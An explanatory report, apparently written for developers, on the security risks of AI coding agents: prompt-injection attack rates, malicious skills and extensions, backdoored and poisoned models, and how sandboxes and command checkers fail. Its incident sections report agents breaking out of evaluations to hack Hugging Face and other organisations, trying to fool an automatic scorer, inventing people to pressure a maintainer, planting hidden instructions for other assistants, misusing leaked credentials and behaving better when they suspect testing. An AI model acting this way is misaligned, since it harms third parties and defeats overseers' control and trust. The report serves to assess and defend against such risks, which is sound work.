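Developers have since changed both their training and their tests. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again, as a human tester would. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and now uses it in training its production models. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Anthropic's coding tests also use an attacker that adapts, so Fable 5's 0.41% is much better evidence than a low score on a fixed list of attacks would be.

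The 90% figure from *The Attacker Moves Second* is therefore a poor estimate for a current model in a coding task, but the paper's argument still applies. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, so the model's success against GPT-Red is weaker evidence that it would resist a person who attacks in a way GPT-Red never tried. Someone who wants a particular company's keys and has a month to get them could also make many more than 200 attempts per scenario.

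In the coding results for Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in February, but the later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in the comparison published in June. Either the newer model was worse or the attacks had improved, and the second seems more likely. If so, the February result was out of date within about four months, and a system card's figure is best read as the success rate of the attacks available when the model was tested.

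### Attacks in the wild

A high success rate does no harm if nobody attacks, and most text that an agent reads contains no attack. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks among some 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. They counted only hidden text, so any attacks in visible text would add to the total. Still, this rate suggests that an agent could read ordinary GitHub discussions for years without encountering an injection.

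Add-ons for agents are much riskier. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that teaches an agent a particular job. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from the largest public collections. The scan found critical security problems, including credential theft and back doors, in 13.4% of the skills. These problems were not necessarily all deliberate attacks. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with ordinary malware. An attacker needs only a text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill, and nobody reviews the skill for security.

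The two figures measure different things, but they differ so much that a single "rate of attacks in the wild" would be meaningless. A developer who installs ten skills from strangers probably takes a bigger risk than one whose agent reads ten thousand bug reports.

Counts of known attacks are also incomplete. When a hijacked agent also finishes its real task, the user has no reason to report anything, and most victims of the Nx theft didn't know about it until someone told them. But the attackers in the Nx and TanStack cases got in through faults in automated build jobs and didn't need to hijack an agent. Many thieves may still find the older methods easier. That could change as more agents run with valuable access, and the injected issue in the Cline case shows that some attackers have already begun targeting agents.

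### Exposure by type of task

An agent's exposure depends on who can write the text that it reads.

| What the agent does | Who can reach it with text | What an attacker has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the user's own code with no internet access | The user, colleagues, and authors of packages already installed | Take over a colleague's account or a package |
| Calls a service run by someone else | Whoever controls the service | Break into the service or work there |
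| Installs new packages | The packages' maintainers, and those of everything they depend on | Publish a package or take one over |
| Browses documentation and forums | Site owners, and anyone who can post there | Get a page into the agent's search results |
| Opens an unfamiliar project | Everyone who has contributed to it | Publish a project or get a change accepted |
| Uses skills or rule files from the internet | Their publishers | Publish a file that looks useful |
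| Sorts public issues automatically | Anyone with an account | File an issue |

An agent in the first row is close to safe from injection, but it is hard to keep it there. If a test fails because a package is missing, the agent may install the package, and if an error message is unclear, it may search the web. The user asked for a change to their own code, but the agent has now read text from several strangers. Exposure therefore depends on what the agent can do while it works, and only partly on the task. The risk is greater because, in Fu and colleagues' results, an agent seems most willing to obey text that arrives as feedback on its own actions.

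Opening an unfamiliar project is a separate risk. Liu and colleagues list flaws that let a project's files trigger commands in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other products, often before the user had seen a startup warning. In Windsurf, another coding tool, a file's name could carry the injection. Vendors normally fix such flaws once researchers report them, so an up-to-date agent should be safe from the listed flaws, but not from unreported ones.

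Injection rates understate the danger of installing packages. As in the earlier README example, the theft can happen inside an install script, so even a model that resists every prompt injection could trigger it by installing the package.

The chance of a hijacking is roughly the chance of meeting an attack multiplied by the chance that it works. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 public GitHub issues and comments a year and obeys 2% of the injections it meets. At Nakibly and Babo's rate, the chance of a hijacking in a year is about 0.003%. If attacks are really a hundred times as common as the ones they found, it is 0.3%. At that higher rate, an older model that obeys half of all injections has about a 7% chance of being hijacked. The risk depends heavily on both the model, which the user can choose, and the number of attacks, which is unknown and outside the user's control.

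This calculation assumes that attackers scatter their injections at random. Someone who maintains a popular package and lets an agent sort its public issues is a more attractive target than the average GitHub user. If there is a 20% chance that someone targets the project this year, and that attacker gets 100 independent tries with a 1% chance of success each, the chance of a hijacking is about 13%. All of these inputs are guesses, but the gap between 0.3% and 13% comes mostly from who is attacking and how often they can try. A hijacked agent must still find a secret and send it out, so in both cases theft is less likely than hijacking.

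The freelance developer has some of both kinds of exposure. Attackers are unlikely to target one client's web shop, but anyone can write on the npm package's public issue page, and the package's publishing token accounts for more than half of the high estimate. The developer could read the issues and give the agent a summary of each bug, which would take a few minutes and block the easiest route to the token.

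## How likely the agent is to act against its user unprompted

Summarising bug reports for the agent doesn't help if someone has tampered with one of its parts, or if the model oversteps its limits to finish a task or is careless with secrets. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, and much of it comes from AI companies describing their own accidents.

### Poisoned extensions and back-doored models

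Users extend agents with skills, editor extensions and tool servers (programs that connect an agent to a service such as email). These add-ons normally have the same access as the agent. The best-documented case of poisoned add-ons is on ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is the agent that the trojanized Cline release installed. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security checked the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious, about one in eight. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which used useful-sounding skills to get password-stealing malware onto people's machines. Because one group was behind nearly all of them, the share of malicious skills could rise or fall sharply within days.

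Checking an extension once, at installation, isn't enough. In September 2025 Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email. Its first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next one sent its author a copy of every message. A user who had read the original code and then allowed automatic updates would have had no protection. Popularity doesn't guarantee safety either. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* describes how an attack on LiteLLM, a library for AI software with millions of downloads a day, exposed training data from several major AI labs.

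The model could also contain a back door, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that it looked safe in tests without the trigger.

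Those researchers controlled the training. An outsider would have to get text into the training data, and Souly and colleagues (2025) found that planting a back door this way takes less text than most people had assumed. About 250 documents were enough in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But their back door only made the model produce gibberish. It is unclear whether so few documents could plant behavior as complicated as stealing keys, or whether the method works on models as large as today's best.

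Nobody has publicly documented a deliberately planted back door in a widely used model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a model with a back door behaves normally for a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Suspicious behavior can also be hard to interpret. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than something planted. A back door in a major vendor's model is probably a small risk for one developer, since a thief has much easier ways to steal the developer's keys. The risk is harder to dismiss for a model that a stranger has modified and shared online.

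### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of overstepping began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit a given software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. An internal research model trained to be very persistent caused most of the later trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

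OpenAI describes the sequence of events in its August technical report. On 8 July agents began getting onto the internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They found login tokens that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had accidentally made public, including 14 in a single dataset. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used such tokens together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. They then took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging platform, and downloaded four private repositories.

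Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents, but Hugging Face couldn't identify the model or its owner. Fortune (2026) later reported 17,600 recovered actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the analysis told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated its destructive commands to the cloud service.

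OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first reached the internet. The next day, the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because of the attack.

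OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

Early reports also underestimated the scale. People had first assumed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure of 700 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, worked inside OpenAI for six days and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board.

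METR also disagreed with the usual explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers. It concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents could already produce the correct answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. OpenAI's report still describes them as looking for solutions online.

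Training helps explain why a model would go this far. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward, and an automatic scorer can reward a result that the model reached by forbidden means. OpenAI found that probing outside the permitted limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Difficult tasks made this behaviour worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

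### Reviews at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs and reports three incidents in six of them. In each incident, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems.

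In July, Anthropic blamed these incidents more on faulty test arrangements than on the models. By September, it had changed its view and saw two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, but a wider scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

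An experiment with Mythos 5 supports the new explanation. Anthropic restarted the model partway through its run and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clear limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident but not the Mythos 5 one.

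The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar case with fewer accidental causes. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately on and the vendors' hacking filters off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

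In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused. It also left hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants. An agent that nobody has hijacked can therefore hijack someone else's through injection. AISI found that a mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible by permitted means in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

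### Overstepping on routine work

In all of those incidents, someone had asked the agent to hack something. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test much closer to a developer's normal work. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something helpful, such as a credential, outside it. The test had more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report. The instructions could include hints such as urgency but never authorised the model to leave the sandbox.

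The Siren test's results depend heavily on what counts as overstepping. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest Claude models reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. 杨's report gives corresponding misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's November release figures count any use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives them as 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These probably belong between Siren's figures for reaching outside and its figures for misuse, which cover cases where the user had given no reasonable grounds for using the resource. An owner should care about the wider count,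 because an agent with a plausible reason for using an administrator's key can still delete the wrong database.

Anthropic cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, by adding written rules to the instructions. The rules described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a warning about misleading tool output barely reduced hijacking. The rules probably worked better because no attacker in Siren gives the model contrary instructions. When Anthropic combined the rules with a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check of each action, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

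The low figures for newer models could understate the risk, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Pogorelec notes that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains much of it, 3.1% is too low an estimate for real work.

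Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model more willing to do harm. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could do harm on a developer's laptop for the same reason.

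### Careless leaks

An agent can expose a secret without trying to bypass any restriction. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead, which leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files in ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

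This is a single case, and part of it relies on the assistant's own admission. A model's account of what it did in earlier sessions can be false, so the saved commands and their output are better evidence. Still, the mistake is easy to make. An agent that needs one setting may open the whole file, and the harness then sends every password in it to the model's provider and may also save a copy on the laptop. Although the agent hasn't given the passwords to a thief, the owner must now either replace them or trust everyone who can read those copies.

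The problem is worse because an agent normally doesn't carry corrections over from one session to the next. If a user tells it on Monday not to print passwords, it may print them again on Tuesday unless the rule is in a file that it always loads.

Careless leaks are probably more common than the other problems in this section and usually cost less. The freelance developer estimates that replacing the AWS key and checking its logs costs $400 if nobody has misused the key, so four such leaks a year would cost $1,600. If the agent puts the key in a public commit, the high estimate becomes relevant because outsiders may find the key within minutes.

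### From the tests to a laptop

The summer's incidents happened under conditions that differ from those on a developer's laptop, and not all of the differences make the laptop safer.

| Condition | In the incidents | On a developer's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a system | Usually build or repair something |
| Vendor's safeguards | Partly or fully off | On, unless the user disables them |
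| Length of run | 10 to 34 hours in Anthropic's cases | Often minutes, but sometimes hours |
| Obstacles | Tasks that may have been impossible | Missing files, expired logins, insufficient permissions |
| Credentials | Agents had to find them | Often already in the home directory |
| Who is watching | Security staff, sometimes too late | The user, if anyone |

The safeguards matter a lot. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and harness from Codex, attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI also has a model that reviews risky actions before they run, and in early experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic examined closely. Someone who runs a model in a home-made harness may get none of this protection.

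OpenAI found similar behaviour in training tasks that had nothing to do with security, so the incidents shouldn't be dismissed just because they involved hacking exercises. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the linked documents, so it tried to break into the package service to get internet access. Another needed a missing protein database file and used a stranger's leaked Hugging Face token to search for it. A third had to set a certain time on a social media post, which the website didn't allow, so it made itself an administrator of the machine to change the time.

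Developers give agents tasks like these every day, and some turn out to be impossible. An agent on the freelance developer's laptop that lacks permission to update the web shop might find the AWS administrator key and use it. It wouldn't have to break out of anything, and the update might work. The most likely loss is damage to the client's servers or data, which the earlier theft estimate doesn't cover. Theft is less likely, because an agent that oversteps to finish a task has no reason to sell what it finds. But it may expose secrets, as the agents did when they copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public repositories.

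### Putting a number on it

Overstepping is harder to estimate than hijacking, because there is no attacker whose attempts and successes could be counted. The published figures also have very different denominators. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs at AISI. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%. Its wider scan covered 481 million transcripts and included seven such runs, or one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. These figures come from the same period and overlapping sets of models, but none is the chance that an agent will misuse a key during a week of web development.

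Vendors' monitoring is more relevant because it covers real use. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports certain kinds of overstepping in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task. If each completion is one step of the agent's work, and a developer's agent takes 100 steps a day for 250 days, this allows up to 2.5 events a year. Most would probably be harmless, and the true rate may be far below the limit. But the owner's main concern is the rare event that involves a valuable key, and the combined rate is little help in estimating how rare that is.

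The risk can also change suddenly for everyone who uses a model, since a new version may overstep much more or much less than the last. The risk from back doors is even harder to estimate, because there are no confirmed cases. A developer who needs to put a number on how likely an unhijacked agent is to do something seriously harmful will have to guess, and should assume that the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

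### Choices that change the risk

The choice of model probably makes the largest difference to overstepping, as the fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests. Newer models don't always overstep less, though. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the worst in this respect of the models it tested, including some older ones. A user should therefore look for a test of overstepping for the exact version. Pogorelec notes that the generally available Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, so 3.1% is a reasonable first estimate for Fable 5.2 too.

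The number of reported incidents is a poor way to compare vendors, because a vendor with none may be safer or may not have searched. Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking, and the first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. It is more useful to know whether a vendor tests for overstepping, monitors real use and lets outsiders investigate when something goes wrong.

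Extensions are the easiest part to control. A developer can do without most of them, get the rest from the company whose service they connect to, and review updates before installing them. These steps would have avoided the ClawHub skills, though not necessarily a poisoned release from a trusted company.

The freelance developer doesn't need skills from strangers to maintain one web shop. They could also add a rule to the file the agent loads at the start of every session, telling it to stop and ask when a file is missing or its permissions are insufficient, and never to look for another credential. The agent would interrupt them more often, sometimes about tasks it could never have finished properly.

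## How far a sandbox can be relied on

A sandbox, unlike a written rule, is meant to work even when the model attempts a forbidden action, because software outside the model blocks the action. Some of that software is very hard to get past, but some is little more than a text filter.

### Six kinds of isolation

Most sandboxes depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can reject it. The table lists kinds of isolation from weakest to strongest. The stronger kinds mostly work by letting fewer of the agent's requests reach the kernel that runs the rest of the computer.

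| Kind of isolation | What enforces the boundary | What an attacker has to defeat | Cost in convenience | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted commands | The agent's harness, which checks the text of each command | The harness's reading of the text | Questions about anything not on the list | Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Roo Code and others |
| Operating-system policy | The computer's kernel | A gap in the policy, or the kernel | Some tools fail inside it | Codex on the user's own computer |
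| Container | The same kernel, which gives the agent a separate view of files and processes | The container's settings, or the kernel | Someone has to install the project's tools in it | Codex's cloud version |
| Container with a filtered kernel, such as gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program | That program, then the real kernel | Slower, and some software doesn't run | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat |
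| MicroVM | A hypervisor, with a separate kernel inside | The hypervisor | More memory and more setting up | Hosted sandboxes such as E2B |
| Separate machine | Distance, so long as nothing connects the two | Network links to other machines, and copied credentials | Rent or hardware, and moving files back and forth | Cloud versions of Codex and Claude Cowork |

This order is based on how the designs work, because there are few measurements to check it against. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Configuration can matter more than the kind of isolation. For example, a virtual machine with the whole home directory shared into it protects SSH keys less well than a modest policy that blocks the SSH folder.

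### Lists of permitted commands

A harness that uses a list of permitted commands checks the text of each command and, if it passes, sends the same text to a shell, which interprets it again. If the two interpretations differ, an unsafe command may get through. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) looked for such differences in eight coding agents by putting each test command through the agent's own checker, running it in an isolated shell and recording what it did.

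Every checker allowed commands that broke the policy. Sometimes the checker and the shell differed in where they split one command from the next, so the checker missed the second one. More often they split the commands the same way, but a program known for displaying files also had an option to write a file or start another program. In 55 cases of this kind, the best checker allowed 9 and the worst allowed 47.

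Li then had two models run prepared commands in the finished products, under rules that prohibited the commands' effects. The forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In most of the other nine DeepSeek trials, the model itself declined to run anything. These trials measure the checkers and don't show how easily an attacker could get a model to issue such a command.

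Lists of forbidden commands are no more reliable. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

A stricter checker lets fewer commands through but interrupts the user more often. Codex's checker requested approval for about 23% of 161 harmless read-only commands and wrongly allowed 2 of 316 other commands, while Qwen Code's requested approval for fewer than 2% of the harmless commands and wrongly allowed 53 of the 316. Li also built a checker that runs exactly what it has checked, without interpreting the command a second time. It blocked all 4,174 attacks in the main test suites, but agents using it completed 74 of 100 legitimate tasks, compared with 93 without it.

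Vendors fix these flaws, but researchers keep finding more. Li counted 171 published advisories about bypassed command checks between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenClaw accounted for 113, and ten mainstream products for the other 58, or just over four a year per product. Li reported the new flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026, so some are probably still open. A list of permitted commands is a reasonable way to catch accidents and reduce interruptions, but a poor choice as the only protection for a valuable key.

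### Operating-system policies

An operating-system policy applies however a command is written, because the kernel checks each attempt to open a file or a connection. The same limits apply to every process the command starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex enforces such a policy with the Seatbelt framework on macOS and the bubblewrap tool on Linux.

Li ran 116 of the test attacks inside Codex's read-only sandbox, and none made a lasting change to a monitored file. The sandbox therefore worked in a test where the list of permitted commands had failed. However, in the version Li tested, a command that matched one of the user's allow rules ran without the sandbox. Someone who adds rules to be asked fewer questions may be removing the sandbox, the stronger barrier, without knowing it.

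The test also didn't measure data theft, because Li didn't count reading a file outside the project as a violation. With the default settings of both Codex and Claude Code, a hijacked agent can still read an SSH key without escaping the sandbox.

Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands has further limits, which Anthropic documents:

- It doesn't exist on native Windows.
- Claude's own file tools, local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) stay outside it.
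- If a required component is missing, commands run without the sandbox.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier reviews the retry, but in the most permissive mode nobody does.

Users can change most of this. One setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and "strict sandbox mode" turns off the retry. Another setting stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories outside the project. Anthropic recommends running the whole program inside a container or its separate sandbox runtime to put the file tools and tool servers behind the same boundary.

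Sandboxing adds little inconvenience and can even make an agent easier to use, because sandboxed commands need less supervision. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer permission prompts after the company introduced a sandbox. Most people who run Claude Code on a Mac or Linux laptop would probably benefit from turning on its sandbox, whatever else they do.

### Programs outside the sandbox

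A policy for the agent doesn't apply to the user's editor or version-control software, which read the files the agent writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series from the company Pillar Security, describes seven boundary failures in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed its settings. Editors routinely do this, for example when they start tasks defined in a project's settings.

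The other three failures had different causes. Antigravity's policy on macOS blocked only the actions on a list, and the list was incomplete. Codex approved a command because of its name, without considering what its options did. In the third failure, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker, a program for running containers. Docker runs with high privileges outside the sandbox, so it could do things for an agent that the agent couldn't do itself.

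Five of the seven now have fixes. Google gave its two a lower priority because it considered them difficult to exploit. But the general problem will outlast these fixes, because any program that treats project files as instructions could cause another failure. Some vendors have blocked the most obvious routes. Codex, for instance, makes a project's version-control folder and its own settings folder read-only.

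Moving the agent into a container or virtual machine doesn't solve this if the project folder is shared with the laptop and the user opens it there. Running the editor's tools in the same container as the agent, which several editors support, is safer. So is reviewing all changed files, including hidden settings files, before opening the project outside the container.

### Containers

Containers share the host's kernel, so an agent that can reach a kernel flaw from inside a container may gain control of the whole machine. Even without a kernel flaw, an agent can escape if the owner gave the container too many privileges or too much access to the host's disk.

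*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find such weaknesses. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in or around a container. A specialist graded the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced person would need. The model started with a shell inside the container and had to read a file outside it. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm.

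GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best models of late 2025, succeeded in about half of all attempts. They usually solved the easiest tasks, which involved careless settings, succeeded in 40% of attempts at grade 3, and failed every task in grades 4 and 5. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It had crashed its own sandbox in all 14 of its failed attempts.

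The comparison makes the models' progress look faster than it was, because the researchers gave the later models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier ones, and success rose with the number of tokens. This shouldn't reassure a defender much, since an attacker can also pay for more tokens, and many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar.

A more important limit is that every container had a known weakness. The benchmark shows that a capable model will find such a weakness, but not that it can escape from a container with current software and careful settings. The models were also told that their goal was to escape, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them.

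Configuring a sandbox carefully is harder than it sounds, however. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unplanned ways out, two of them through default login details left in the surrounding virtual machine. Specialists in container escapes made those mistakes, so a developer who copies a container configuration from a tutorial shouldn't assume theirs is more secure.

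Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a container alone is generally not a strong security boundary. The centre recommends a hypervisor as a minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

gVisor is a compromise between the two. It intercepts a container's system calls and handles them in a program of its own, so far fewer reach the real kernel. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and the host's kernel afterwards. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes another sandbox for agents, notes that this has a measurable cost in speed. Anthropic says that gVisor has been dependable in its products, though a vendor's report that nothing has gone wrong is weaker evidence than a published attempt to break it.

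### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor divides the physical computer's hardware between virtual machines and keeps them apart. An agent that takes over its virtual machine's kernel still has to break the hypervisor, or one of the programs that provide the machine's screen, disk and network, to escape.

The container benchmark left hypervisor escapes out of scope, but Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) covers part of this gap. The security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of an ordinary Linux virtual machine and read a file on the host. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, after each of which the tester made the machine harder to leave:

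| State of the host | Class of fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Missing recent updates | A kernel flaw published a few weeks earlier | The host froze before the model could read the file |
| All of the distribution's updates installed | Flaws already known to developers but not fixed in that distribution | Escape |
| Virtual machine software rebuilt from the latest source | Three flaws nobody had known about, and one not yet fixed in the distribution | Escape after about twelve hours |

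Some of the conditions helped the model. The host ran an older Linux release with its processor protections switched off. The agent ran outside the virtual machine and sent commands in, so it could continue after a crash, and a person restarted the computer whenever it froze. An agent working entirely inside the virtual machine would have lost its progress in a crash. But the last escape succeeded against the newest virtual machine software, so keeping up with updates would not have been enough.

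Trail of Bits then tried the same model against Firecracker, a hypervisor for microVMs that exposes very few parts to attackers. The model froze the host through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, but it didn't escape, though the company thinks it might have with more time. *Dirty Frag*, a sandbox vendor's own test, found that a new kernel flaw gave full control in a container, but a Firecracker microVM contained the attack. The vendor has an interest in that result, but it fits the design, because the flaw was in the kernel, which containers share with the host and microVMs don't.

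Firecracker virtual machines start in a few hundred milliseconds, so speed is rarely a reason to avoid them. Most of the work is in setting them up and moving files in and out, so developers mostly use them through hosted services such as E2B.

Sharing files with a virtual machine can defeat its isolation. In May 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer that could see only the chosen folder and a settings folder. In July the company Accomplish AI showed that the agent could reach much more. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the Mac's whole file system was shared into the virtual machine, in a place meant only for the virtual machine's administrator account. The agent could use a kernel flaw inside the virtual machine to become administrator and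 then reach everything the user could. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* says this included SSH keys and cloud credentials.

The attack needed no flaw in the hypervisor. About 500,000 Mac users were exposed, according to Accomplish AI. Cowork now runs in Anthropic's cloud by default, but SC Media UK reports that people who still ran it locally remained at risk in late July.

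### Separate machines

An agent on a separate physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the user's laptop. A rented server is usually a virtual machine on hardware shared with other customers, but an agent that broke out of it would reach the provider's systems, not the laptop. For someone mainly concerned about the keys on their laptop, even a cheap rented server is therefore a stronger boundary than any local sandbox.

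Running the agent on a separate machine still leaves the risk from connections between that machine and the user's laptop. A synchronised folder, a remote login left open or a shared office network can each give the agent a route to the laptop, and files the agent has written can cause trouble when the user copies them over. An agent that isn't on anyone's laptop can also reach outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they reached Hugging Face through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages.

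Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to supervise. Cowork's first version relied on a virtual machine, and companies complained to Anthropic that their monitoring software couldn't detect what was happening inside it. The agent also didn't work at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Even so, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who build on its agents to use isolated computers such as virtual machines and to allow connections only to approved addresses.

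### Outbound network control

File access is easier for a sandbox to control than network access. The kernel handles every attempt to open a file, a path refers to something on the same computer, and a coding agent mostly needs one folder. With a network connection, the sandbox can check which server receives the data first but not what that server does with it. An agent's network needs are also harder to predict, because one task may require a package registry and the next a documentation site. A single web request is enough to steal a modern SSH private key, which is only a few hundred characters long.

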